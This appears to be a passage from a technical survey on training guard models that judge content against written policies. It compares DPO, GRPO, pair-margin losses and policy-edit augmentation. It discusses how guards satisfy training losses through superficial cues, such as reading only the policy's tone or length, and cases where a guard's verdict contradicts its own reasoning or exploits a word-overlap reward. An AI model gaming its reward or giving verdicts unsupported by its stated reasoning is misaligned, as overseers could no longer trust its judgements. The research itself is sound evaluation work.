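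Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely, so the average reward is 2.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes A more likely but also makes B, the best answer, less likely. With $\beta = 2$, training ends near $\theta = 0.5$, where B's probability has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2 to 1.88. Unlimited, perfectly sampled data would not help. If most comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would move $\theta$ the other way and make B more likely.

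A guard can have a similar problem if its parameters tie policies together. Take an extreme case, in which training can only shift the rifle post's two scores by the same amount. The table shows where each loss is lowest, starting from +3 and +2:

| Loss | Marketplace rows : forum rows | Marketplace score | Forum score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 : 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
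| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 : 2 | −3.9 | −4.9 | 1 of 2 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 : 2 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 1 of 2 |

With equal numbers of rows, DPO leaves the guard where it started, because the two preferences cancel. Doubling the forum rows makes the guard confidently allow the post on both sites. Cross-entropy gets both verdicts right with balanced rows, since the starting gap already has the right sign and only the midpoint is wrong. With unbalanced rows, it also gets the marketplace verdict wrong, but only narrowly, at 49%. A real guard is much more flexible than this one, so the effect should be milder.

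Gopalan and colleagues' fix for DPO, called AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset for each answer in the training data. It limits the offsets to changes in reward that would not affect the model under ordinary reinforcement learning, so they can account for what the model cannot represent. Training on general preference data raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of exam questions from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

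AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when training changed only a small LoRA adapter or the last layer. This could matter for guards such as CoPE, which is a LoRA adapter. But the experiments used exam questions and general preference data, so they do not show how much DPO's misspecification affects verdicts when the policy changes.

### Weights, batches and stages

Loss values are a poor guide to choosing the weights, because terms with similar losses can have very different gradients. In the rifle example, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts with a loss of 0.693, not far below the pair margin's 1, but with equal weights it contributes less than 3% of the total gradient on the forum score. DPO would need a weight of about 18 to match cross-entropy's initial gradient. This wouldn't matter if DPO were the only loss, because Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels the overall scale of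 the gradient. The pair margin's weight is easier to choose, since it has no effect on a pair once the gap reaches $m$, and Song and colleagues found that moderate changes to their weights made little difference.

The pair term needs the scores for both halves of a flip pair in the same training step. Keeping the halves together also helps training with the cross-entropy term. A batch with only the forum half makes the guard more lenient about rifles in general, and a later batch with only the marketplace half reverses this. In a joint batch, these effects partly cancel, and both policies get equal weight.

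Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, build batches in this way, though for consistency rather than flips. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and records of agents' actions, and kept several versions of each case in the same batch. The loss combines three terms:

- cross-entropy on each version
- a contrastive term that pulls together the internal representations of versions with the same case and label, and pushes all others apart
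- a calibration term that penalises the guard for being more confident in one version than its accuracy on the others justifies, and penalises underconfidence less

The two members of a flip pair have different labels, so they would count as "others" in the contrastive term. The same term could therefore separate flip pairs and keep rewordings together, but Pham and colleagues did not train on policy changes.

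The trained 0.6-billion-parameter guard scored 18 F1 points higher than its base model on DynaBench, whose policies it had not seen, and 61 points higher on another policy test. Its confidence also matched its accuracy much better. These gains come from the full recipe, so they do not isolate the effect of the batching or any one term.

Training in stages is more common than using every term from the start. *SafeVision* (2025) trains an image guard first using cross-entropy with extra weight on the verdict tokens, then using DPO on difficult cases. PolicyShiftGuard adds its pair term only in the second stage.

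This order particularly helps DPO because the reference is usually the model at the end of the first stage. The more verdicts that stage gets right, the fewer rows start with a reference that favors the wrong verdict. Song and colleagues report that, after its first stage, the larger PolicyShiftGuard model was wrong on about 12% of test items under familiar policies and 33% under held-out ones. If a reference were wrong at the held-out rate, premature satisfaction could affect a third of the rows.

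A last stage with only relative terms would have no absolute term to correct those errors, which is a reason to keep cross-entropy in the loss throughout. However, cross-entropy does not always prevent damage. Song and colleagues' second stage did damage without the pair term, even though cross-entropy was still in the loss.

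## Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Cross-entropy, pair terms and DPO all train a guard on answers prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the guard writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This suits guards that reason in writing, because developers need only the correct verdict, not a written explanation for the guard to copy.

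The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, where "policy" again means the trained model. Given one written policy and one piece of content, the guard samples $K$ answers, often eight. Each answer earns a reward $R_i$, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_K)},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If all $K$ answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

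All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so GRPO never compares the marketplace verdict on the rifle post with the forum verdict. A guard that blocks the post on both sites earns half the available reward, and it can earn the rest only by getting the forum verdict right in that verdict's own group. A reward could include a bonus for getting both verdicts right, but none of the guards in this section was trained with one.

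Suppose a guard answers with one token and ignores the policy, with log-odds of 3 for "violates" on both sites, so it outputs "violates" 95% of the time. In groups of eight answers, about 68% are then entirely wrong on the forum and entirely correct on the marketplace, so most groups provide no training signal. Each remaining group pushes the score in the right direction by $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ is its share of correct answers. Averaged over all groups, the push on the forum score is about 0.11, compared with 0.95 from cross-entropy.

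The marketplace score gets an equal push the other way, because one correct answer in eight has the same effect as seven. GRPO therefore starts by separating the two scores, as the pair margin does, but its push, unlike the pair margin's, weakens as the content prior gets stronger. At log-odds of 5, about 95% of groups provide no training signal.

### SafePO

Feng and colleagues adapted GRPO for AdaGuard, which writes an analysis and then lists the violated rules. A simple right-or-wrong reward would treat an incomplete list like a completely wrong one. Their method, SafePO, gives partial credit instead:

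$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{exact list} \\ 0.8 + 0.15\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{right rules, wrong order} \\ -0.5 + F_{\text{set}} + 0.25\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{wrong or missing rules} \\ -1 & \text{invalid answer.} \end{cases}$$

$F_{\text{set}}$ is twice the number of rules that the two lists share, divided by their combined length. $F_{\text{seq}}$ is the same, but counts only shared rules that appear in the same order. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5, the rewards are:

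| Guard's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1 |
| 5, 2 | 0.875 |
| 2, 5, 7 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.50 |
| No violation | −0.50 |
| A rule that is not in the policy | −1 |

Long answers that are not exactly right lose up to another 0.05. If an edited policy permits both actions, "no violation" earns 1 and "2, 5" earns −0.5. A guard that gives the same answer under both policies therefore averages at most 0.25.

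SafePO also assigns a fixed one third of the training signal to the analysis and two thirds to the verdict and its formatting. With a 150-token analysis and a three-token verdict, each verdict token counts 100 times as much as an analysis token. Within each part, SafePO weights tokens using a separate model that predicts the final reward after every token. Tokens that raise this prediction get more weight in answers that did better than the group's average, and tokens that lower it get more weight in worse answers.

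A reference term keeps the guard close to its supervised version, including any content prior that version still has. Here the term is a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005.

### Two guards on each other's benchmarks

Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard on their own AdaptiveSafety test set and on DynaBench, and ran DynaGuard on both.

| Model | Accuracy, AdaptiveSafety (%) | Accuracy, DynaBench (%) |
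|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3 | 74.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

Each family does better on its own developers' benchmark. The smallest AdaGuard is right 82.6% of the time on AdaptiveSafety but does no better than chance on DynaBench. Some of the difference comes from the material, since AdaptiveSafety consists mostly of records of agents' actions and DynaBench of conversations. Even so, a guard that had learned to apply written rules in general should lose less accuracy when the benchmark changes. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, beats DynaGuard on both benchmarks and AdaGuard on DynaBench.

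The comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning helps, because DynaGuard's training also included GRPO. Neither set of scores measures flips.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

AdaGuard's results before and after SafePO are mixed. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.5% on AdaptiveSafety and from 74.8% to 76.8% on DynaBench, or 11 more correct verdicts on each test. The 4B model's accuracy fell slightly on both, from 89.9% to 89.3% and from 72.6% to 71.8%. These are single runs, and the earlier scores come from an older version of the test software, so the differences could be due to chance or to the software. No experiment isolates the effect of the partial credit, the fixed weights or the token weighting.

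*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a guard that picks relevant policies from a library and then applies them to an agent's record. Supervised training raised the average F1 over six benchmarks from 58.5% to 87.0%, and GRPO raised it to 88.2%. On one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, GRPO lowered F1 from 72.2% to 62.8%.

The guard's selection included the right policy 98.5% of the time after GRPO, up from about 94.4%. But the guard also picked 3.2 policies per record instead of 1.9, and the reward doesn't penalize extra ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from picking more policies rather than picking more accurately.

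The choice of reward also affects which errors a guard makes. In *MedGuardBench* (2026), which covers guards for patients' medical questions, the reward emphasised finding every risk category. Guards trained with GRPO caught the largest share of unsafe cases, but guards trained with another method from the same supervised models had the best verdict accuracy.

The largest gains come from a second guard also called AdaGuard, by Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One. On policies held out from training, GRPO raised F1 from 76.5% to 80.1% for one four-billion-parameter model and from 46.3% to 64.5% for another. These scores were measured in a mode where the guard chooses when to reason. It almost never reasoned after supervised training, but did so for roughly a third of the policies after GRPO, so part of the gain probably comes from switching reasoning back on.

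### SafeGuard-VL and the policy it was trained on

SafeGuard-VL, the image guard from the CVPR 2026 paper *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, learns to give verdicts only during reinforcement learning. In the first stage, it learns to describe about 100,000 unsafe images. Its own captions tend to leave out the unsafe details, so a more permissive model adds them. In the second stage, GRPO rewards correct verdicts on images paired with policies.

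The researchers also trained models under a single policy and tested them under all five SafeEditBench policies, which range from L1, which allows every image, to L5, which is very restrictive. The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other policies, in percent.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
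| GRPO on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| GRPO on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| GRPO on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| SafeGuard-VL, GRPO only | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL, GRPO only, edited images | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

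Supervised training on L1 produced a guard that allows everything. GRPO avoided this, but partly because it taught the model so little. It raised accuracy on L1 by only 2.5 points, although the correct answer was always "safe". One possible reason is that when the model confidently flags an image, all its sampled answers are wrong, so the group provides no training signal. Supervised training on L5 raised accuracy under that policy by 14.0 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.5. L4 was the exception, with GRPO gaining 4.3 points and supervised training 2.8.

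The last two rows are versions of SafeGuard-VL without the caption stage. The first scores 45.6 overall, below the untrained model's 48.7. Adding images with the unsafe parts edited out raised the score to 49.4. On PolicyShiftBench, Song and colleagues found that the GRPO-only guard's PSS was no higher than its untrained base model's.

The paper's best evidence for reinforcement learning is a comparison with QwenGuard-7B, a guard trained on the same data with supervised learning. QwenGuard scored higher on the benchmark that matches this data (84.6 against 71.8) but lower on SafeEditBench (32.8 against 45.6). It averaged 36.0 on general image questions, compared with 57.0 for the GRPO-only guard and 56.9 for the untrained model. GRPO did much less damage than supervised training under a fixed policy, but this doesn't show that it teaches a guard to follow a new policy.

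### Short verdicts against written reasoning

Song and colleagues trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard that reason before answering. In the first stage, the model imitated short explanations written by another model that already knew the correct verdict. In the second, reinforcement learning gave −3 for a wrong verdict, −2 for a correct "violates" with the wrong risk category, and between 1.25 and 2.75 for a fully correct answer, depending on how a judge model rated its reasoning. The results for the 7B model, averaged over familiar and held-out policies, are:

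| Training | F1 (%) | PSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, short verdicts | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Stage 1, with reasoning | 64.0 | 50.9 |
| Stage 2, short verdicts and the pair term | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Stage 2, short verdicts without the pair term | 59.2 | – |
| Stage 2, reinforcement learning with reasoning | 64.6 | 52.1 |

After the second stage, short verdicts score 12.3 F1 points higher than verdicts with reasoning. That gap combines the effects of reasoning, reinforcement learning and the pair term, and without the pair term short verdicts score lower. The 8.9-point gap in the first stage is a cleaner comparison because both versions use ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning itself had little effect on the reasoning model, raising its F1 by 0.6 points at 7B and lowering it by 0.4 at 3B.

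General models, by contrast, did better with reasoning on both PolicyShiftBench and Li and colleagues' deletion probe. The training explanations may be the cause, because a model that learns to justify a given verdict doesn't necessarily learn to work one out. The result is therefore evidence against this way of training reasoning more than against reasoning in general.

### What the extra seconds buy

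Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured several text guards with different amounts of reasoning. F1 is measured on their held-out policies, and time is averaged over all their tests.

| Guard | Reasoning | F1 (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One's AdaGuard, 4B | Off | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| | Guard chooses | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| | Always on | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Off | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| | On | 79.4 | 6.7 |
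| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| | Medium | 86.6 | 22.1 |
| | High | 77.7 | 63.0 |

The test policies come from the same pipeline as AdaGuard's training data, so comparisons within one guard are more reliable than comparisons between guards. Reasoning every time raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points but took 4.4 times as long. The other two guards did not improve with more reasoning, and gpt-oss-safeguard lost nine points at the highest reasoning setting. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which answers in about five tokens, takes 0.16 seconds per image.

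Reasoning helps most on hard cases, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues identify by disagreement among three models. On these it raised the supervised AdaGuard's F1 by seven to nine points, while scores on easy cases barely changed. Flip pairs in which a small edit changes the verdict are probably hard in this sense, so an average over ordinary traffic may understate how much reasoning helps with them.

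To teach the guard when to reason, the researchers also sampled a verdict without reasoning and compared it with the verdict reached after reasoning. Correcting a wrong verdict added 1.5 to the reward, and making a correct one wrong subtracted 1.25. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and made about 17% wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out. Some of the changes may be sampling noise, because the two verdicts were sampled separately. Without this comparison in the reward, the guard soon reasoned about nearly every policy, with almost the same F1.

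### Verdicts that contradict their reasoning

Written reasoning can help a moderator check a verdict, but only if the verdict follows from it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers described a harmful request and then called it safe, while others explained why a request was acceptable and then blocked it. On the rifle post, a guard could correctly write that the forum allows sales to licence holders and still answer "violates" because its verdict followed the content prior. ConsisGuard uses one fixed policy, so its tests don't measure how often this happens on flip pairs.

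Wang, Chu and colleagues reduced the contradictions by discarding training examples whose reasoning misapplied the policy or didn't support the verdict. They also trained the model to keep the internal activations behind its reasoning and its verdict close to those in consistent examples. This second step raised the 7B guard's F1 from 81.1% to 81.6% on prompts and from 80.8% to 81.7% on responses.

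More consistent answers were not always more accurate, since a model's reasoning and verdict can agree and both be wrong. A judge model gave a version trained with DPO a higher consistency score than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 out of 10 on prompts), but the DPO version's F1 was 0.9 points lower.

Rewarding only the verdict does nothing to prevent contradictions. A guard choosing between two verdicts is often right by luck, and GRPO then reinforces the whole answer, including any faulty reasoning. SafePO's list of rules makes lucky guesses rarer when there is a violation, but "no violation" is still easy to guess, and the reward never depends on the analysis.

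Rewarding the explanation's wording can also backfire. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) first rewarded word overlap with a reference answer, and their guard could score well with a "harmful" label and an explanation that the request was harmless. They replaced this reward with a judge model that rewards the guard only if the label is correct and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference explanation. The judge adds computation during training but no delay when the guard is in use.

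## Superficial cues that satisfy the loss

Every loss on flip pairs compares verdicts with labels, and a guard can often match the labels without applying any rule to the content. Training on flip pairs prevents a guard from ignoring the policy, but is much less effective at preventing it from ignoring the content.

### Reading only the policy

Take a training set that consists entirely of flip pairs. A guard that sees only the content gets exactly half the rows right. A guard that sees only the policy has no such limit. Let $w_p$ be the share of rows that use policy $p$, and $r_p$ the share of those rows whose correct verdict is "violates". The best policy-only guard gives each policy its majority verdict, so its accuracy is

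$$\sum_p w_p \max(r_p,\, 1 - r_p).$$

If the marketplace's policy blocks every post in the set and the hunting forum's policy permits every post, this is 100%.

None of the losses penalises a guard that ignores the post and judges by the policy alone. Suppose a guard scores every post 5 under the marketplace's policy and −5 under the forum's. Its cross-entropy is 0.007 per row, its pair margin with $m = 4$ is zero, and its PSS is 100%. The pair margin rewards only $d(x,p)$, the part of the score that varies with the policy. But $d$ can depend on the policy alone, and learning one label per policy is easier than learning how a rule applies to a post.

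A more capable guard could give each post a severity $c(x)$ and each policy a strictness $t(p)$, then block whenever $c(x) + t(p) > 0$. This guard uses both inputs but never checks which rule applies to which content. It can still get every verdict right if each stricter policy forbids everything the looser ones forbid and more. CoPE's five levels of strictness come close to meeting this condition, as do the severity cut-offs that Jiang and colleagues used for their guidelines.

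### Crossed verdicts

The solution is to include pairs of posts and policies in which each policy bans the post that the other allows. For example, a hunting forum might allow offers of weapons but ban alcohol adverts, while a brewers' forum allows alcohol adverts but bans offers of weapons.

| | Hunting forum | Brewers' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle post | allowed | violates |
| Beer advert | violates | allowed |

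Each post now gets both verdicts, and so does each policy. A content-only guard gets two of the four right, and so does a policy-only guard. The guard that adds severity and strictness fails too. To get all four right, it would need

$$[c(\text{rifle}) + t(\text{brewers})] + [c(\text{beer}) + t(\text{hunting})] > 0$$

and also

$$[c(\text{rifle}) + t(\text{hunting})] + [c(\text{beer}) + t(\text{brewers})] < 0.$$

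Both sums contain the same four terms, so this is impossible. The guard can get at most three verdicts right. Its average pair margin loss can't fall below $m$, and its cross-entropy can't fall below 0.69 per row. A guard that ignores the policy has the same lower bounds on both losses.

Verdicts can cross only when each policy forbids something the other allows, not when one policy is just stricter. Some of CoPE's smaller variants differ in this way. If one variant stops protecting one group and another stops protecting a different group, their verdicts on insults against the two groups cross.

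Song and colleagues publish the executable rules behind PolicyShiftBench, so readers can check the policies for crossings. In the Adaptive Split, six risk categories have more than one policy. The policies form a ladder in five of them (violence, regulated goods, cultural sensitivity, privacy and text in images) and cross only in nudity. The social media policy permits a nude classical painting and blocks sex toys, while the lingerie shop's policy does the opposite. In the Shift Split, four categories have more than one policy, and the policies cross in two of them. Three of the seven policy pairs written for the second training stage also cross.

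A guard could therefore learn to answer much of this benchmark from severity and strictness alone. The prompts make that harder because each contains seven policies, and a strict privacy policy often appears alongside an allowed image that has nothing to do with privacy.

The bank's identity-check policy permits a photo of an identity card and blocks a selfie, the reverse of the familiar social media privacy policy. After training, the 3B model got only 10.7% of the bank's items right, down from 62.0% before. The drop is weak evidence of lost ability, because the untrained model blocked about 60% of all items under held-out policies whether or not they were violations, which is enough to score well under a policy that blocks nearly everything.

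### A policy-only baseline

Researchers can measure the policy-only shortcut in two ways. The first is to train a small classifier on the policy text and labels, without the content. On flip pairs with well-crossed policies, its accuracy should be close to 50%, and much higher accuracy means the policy text alone helps predict the label. The second is to give the trained guard each policy with "N/A" in place of the content, which shows whether the guard has a default verdict for that policy.

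Neither Song and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a policy-only baseline. The closest is a method that Pham and colleagues compare with their own calibration method in their work on UniGuard. It gives the guard a meaningless input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and uses the output to correct the guard's confidence on real inputs. They note that this can reveal a default bias toward "safe" or "unsafe", but they don't report that bias for individual policies.

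A policy-only baseline would miss the guard that adds severity and strictness. To catch it, one can count how often a guard gets all four verdicts right in a crossed square like the one above. Random guessing gets all four right 6% of the time, and the additive guard never does.

### Tests for particular cues

A policy offers several cues that can stand in for its rules. Each has a test that an operator can run on a finished guard:

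| Cue | Test | Sign that the guard uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or lenient tone | Put the hunting forum's rules under the heading "Zero tolerance" | It blocks the rifle post |
| Position and identifiers | Shuffle and rename the rules | The verdict changes, or the guard names the wrong rule |
| Length | Add prohibitions on unrelated subjects, such as spam | The verdict changes |
| Memorised policies | Reverse one rule in a policy from the training set | The old verdict remains |
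| Any edit at all | Edit a rule that has nothing to do with the post | The verdict changes |

A guard can pass either of the last two tests alone for the wrong reason, so the useful measure is the difference between the two flip rates. If a guard changes 80% of its verdicts after relevant edits and 30% after irrelevant ones, much of its apparent responsiveness is unrelated to the rules.

In PolicyShiftBench, a policy's tone and the lengths of its condition lists vary with its strictness. Every policy includes a one-line principle, which is "Zero Tolerance" for the strictest nudity and substance policies and "Minimal Intervention" for the most permissive violence policy. The strictest violence policy lists 11 blocked conditions and two allowed ones, while the most permissive lists two blocked and eight allowed. A guard could do fairly well by reading the principle or comparing the lengths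 of the two lists. Swapping the principles between policies would be an easy way to test whether a guard relies on them, because the labels come from the executable rules and would stay the same. Song and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Randomising order and identifiers

A guard trained on policies in a fixed order can learn that category 06 means privacy, or that the third paragraph is usually the one that matters. To prevent this, in the first training stage Song and colleagues randomise the order of the policies, their identifiers and each category's slot, and change the correct answer to match. They also trained models without the randomisation.

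For the 7B model, randomisation raised average F1 by 7.2 points, from 65.7% to 72.9%. Most of the gain came from familiar policies, where F1 rose from about 78% to 87.8%. On held-out policies, F1 rose from about 53% to 57.9%, but PSS fell from 67.2% to 57.5%. The 3B model gained only 1.2 points of average F1.

Song and colleagues conclude that randomisation reduces reliance on order and identifiers but isn't enough for stable adaptation to new policies. That seems right, since randomising the prompt doesn't change each policy's tone, length or strictness. The fall in PSS has other possible causes. F1 can rise in the three held-out categories with only one policy each, and PSS barely reflects those gains. Each figure also comes from one training run, and a repeat might shrink the 9.7-point difference.

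### Never repeating a policy list

Li and colleagues go further for LPG, their guard that reasons mostly in internal states, by designing its training data so that no example is paired with the same policy list twice. They first rewrote the categories of each source dataset as one-sentence rules, such as a ban on instructions for making illegal drugs. Each example then gets its own list of four to ten rules, drawn at random and shuffled. If the content is unsafe, the list always includes the rule it breaks. In 30% of cases, the list also includes one or two rules from another dataset, so the guard trains on different styles of rule in the same list.

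Individual rules can leak the label even when a guard sees each list only once and so can't memorise a verdict for it. Suppose a dataset has 14 rules, each list has seven, every unsafe item breaks exactly one rule, and 40% of unsafe items break the privacy rule. The privacy rule appears in 68% of the lists for unsafe items but only 50% of the lists for safe ones. A guard that sees only the list could answer "violates" whenever the privacy rule is present and be right 59% of the time on balanced data. Adding the commonly broken rules to more of the safe lists would remove this cue.

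The design also does little to reduce the content prior. Nearly half of the 40,000 examples come from general safety datasets, where the list of rules for an unsafe item always includes the one it breaks, so the content alone determines the verdict.

No experiment isolates the effect of the rule against repeated lists, but Li and colleagues tested LPG on an altered version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled half the policies and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples. The four-billion-parameter DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original to 59.5% on the altered version, while the accuracy of LPG, which is the same size, fell from 73.9% to 72.2%. A version of LPG trained on the same data but without internal reasoning steps scored 68.1% on the altered test, so the data probably account for much of the advantage. But the two guards' training sets differ in many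 ways besides repetition, and the eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 71.8% on the altered test, nearly matching LPG.

### More policies from one domain

Adding policies to the training data doesn't necessarily teach a guard to read new ones. UniGuard's standard training data contain no external policies. Pham and colleagues added examples built from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, which pairs records of web agents with policies, and measured F1 on three benchmarks:

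| Benchmark | Without added policies (%) | With added policies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| DynaBench | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.5 |

The guard improved by 5.5 points in the domain of the added policies and by less than half a point elsewhere. If the policies had taught the guard a general skill, its DynaBench score should have risen more, because verdicts there also depend on a supplied policy. The guard may have memorised links between policies and labels, or it may have become better at reading the records of web agents. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

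### Augmented Policy Training

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that guards overfit the policies they train on. They compared five guards with the general models they were built from, or with close relatives of those models. The familiar test, Aegis 2.0, uses common harm categories. The unfamiliar test, FinancialRisk, has eight categories for financial services, including misconduct and confidential disclosure. The table gives F1 in percent.

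| Guard | Aegis, guard | Aegis, general model | FinancialRisk, guard | FinancialRisk, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 72 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

On the financial policy, four of the five guards did worse than the general model. The guards and the general model judged the same items, so the difficulty of the content can't explain the gap. The gap could still come from a narrower definition of harm that the guards learned from the training content rather than from the training policies.

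Scores for naming the violated category give better evidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Aegis, whose policy lists the same 12 categories in the same order every time, so a model can learn that "S5" means drugs without reading the list. After fine-tuning, the model's F1 for naming the category was 80% on Aegis but 2% on FinancialRisk, down from 19% before fine-tuning.

Augmented Policy Training adds an altered copy of each of the 24,096 training examples. It alters them in two ways:

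- **Category deletion** removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. An unsafe request always keeps at least one category that it violates, so the verdict stays the same, but the category number may change. When two earlier categories disappear, the answer for a question about injecting drugs goes from S5 to S3.
- **Guideline editing** has Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the policy so that a safe request becomes unsafe. In 2,964 cases it changed an existing category, for example by extending the harassment rules to cover requests for lists of insults. In 4,788 cases it added a thirteenth category.

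A flip pair consists of an original example and its edited copy. In all 7,752 pairs, the standard policy permits the request and the edited policy blocks it. Liu and colleagues chose this direction because an unsafe request may violate several categories, which makes it harder to edit a policy to permit the request. This allows the policy-only shortcut in nearly pure form, because a guard can classify every edited copy correctly just by detecting that the policy isn't the standard one.

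Their ablation on FinancialRisk suggests that this happened. All the rows use Llama 3.2 1B.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 99 | 55 | 71 |
| Aegis with every example duplicated | 99 | 51 | 67 |
| With shuffled categories | 99 | 58 | 73 |
| With category deletion | 98 | 64 | 77 |
| With guideline editing | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| With deletion and editing | 90 | 78 | 83 |
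| With deletion, editing and shuffling | 89 | 77 | 83 |

With guideline editing alone, the model flagged everything in FinancialRisk. Every training example with a non-standard policy was labeled "unsafe", and all of FinancialRisk's policies are non-standard. Liu and colleagues describe the model as overly sensitive to potential violations, and the extra unsafe examples may have contributed to this. Running the same model under the standard Aegis policy would show whether it was reacting to non-standard policies or flagging too much in general, but they don't report this test.

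The edited examples include no altered policies under which the correct verdict is "safe", and category deletion adds 4,138 of them. The two methods together do better than either alone. An altered policy is still a cue for "unsafe", though a weaker one, since 83% of the altered copies are unsafe, compared with 51% of the originals. A thirteenth category also still always means "unsafe". Adding an irrelevant thirteenth category to some of the safe examples would fix this. Feng and colleagues do something similar for AdaGuard when they add rules that the agent did not break.

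Some of the edited labels are also doubtful. In one request, the user asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. The new category forbids advocating eating endangered animals or pets, and the label is "unsafe", although the user only asked a question.

The complete method raised Llama 3.2 1B's F1 on FinancialRisk to 83%, level with Granite Guardian, which has eight times as many parameters, and left its Aegis score at 87%. Its F1 for naming the violated category rose from 2% to 39%. Gemma 2 2B benefited less. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its FinancialRisk score from 81% to 75%, and Augmented Policy Training raised it to 80%, so the method mostly recovered what fine-tuning had lost. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests under partly new categories, Gemma caught 57% of the requests after Augmented Policy Training, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning.

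FinancialRisk was not entirely unseen either, because Liu and colleagues used 800 other items from it for validation while developing the models. The financial policy may therefore have influenced their choices. On two other tests, one medical and one based on regulations, Llama caught more violations with their method than with ordinary fine-tuning (99% against 94%, and 77% against 60%). Both tests contain only unsafe requests, so the gains could come from better judgement or from a greater readiness to flag. Liu and colleagues report no policy-only baseline for any of these tests.

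### When edited pairs fail to generalise

Researchers had the same problem earlier, when they edited content instead of policies. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original reviews or only the edited ones did worse on the other set, because each set had its own superficial cues. Training on both sets made classifiers rely much less on those cues.

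Joshi and He later found, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), that such pairs often fail to help on new kinds of examples. They attribute this to features the editors leave unchanged. Suppose a verdict properly depends on two features, and the editors only change one of them. The other is then identical in both halves of every pair while the label flips, so it looks irrelevant, and the classifier learns to give it too little weight. Joshi and He also found that edited pairs can strengthen superficial cues already in the data.

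The content never changes within a flip pair, so the policy-only shortcut can be seen as an extreme case of the effect that Joshi and He describe. Crossed verdicts work because they vary both inputs. Similarly, if every training edit removes a prohibition, the policy's exceptions stay the same while the verdict flips, and a guard may learn to ignore them. It would then handle the deletion of "no offers of weapons" correctly but miss the removal of the clause that lets licence holders buy rifles.

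A team can test for this by holding out one type of edit from training, instead of a set of policies. For example, it could train a guard on pairs that differ in a prohibition or a numerical limit, then measure PSS on pairs that differ only in an exception.
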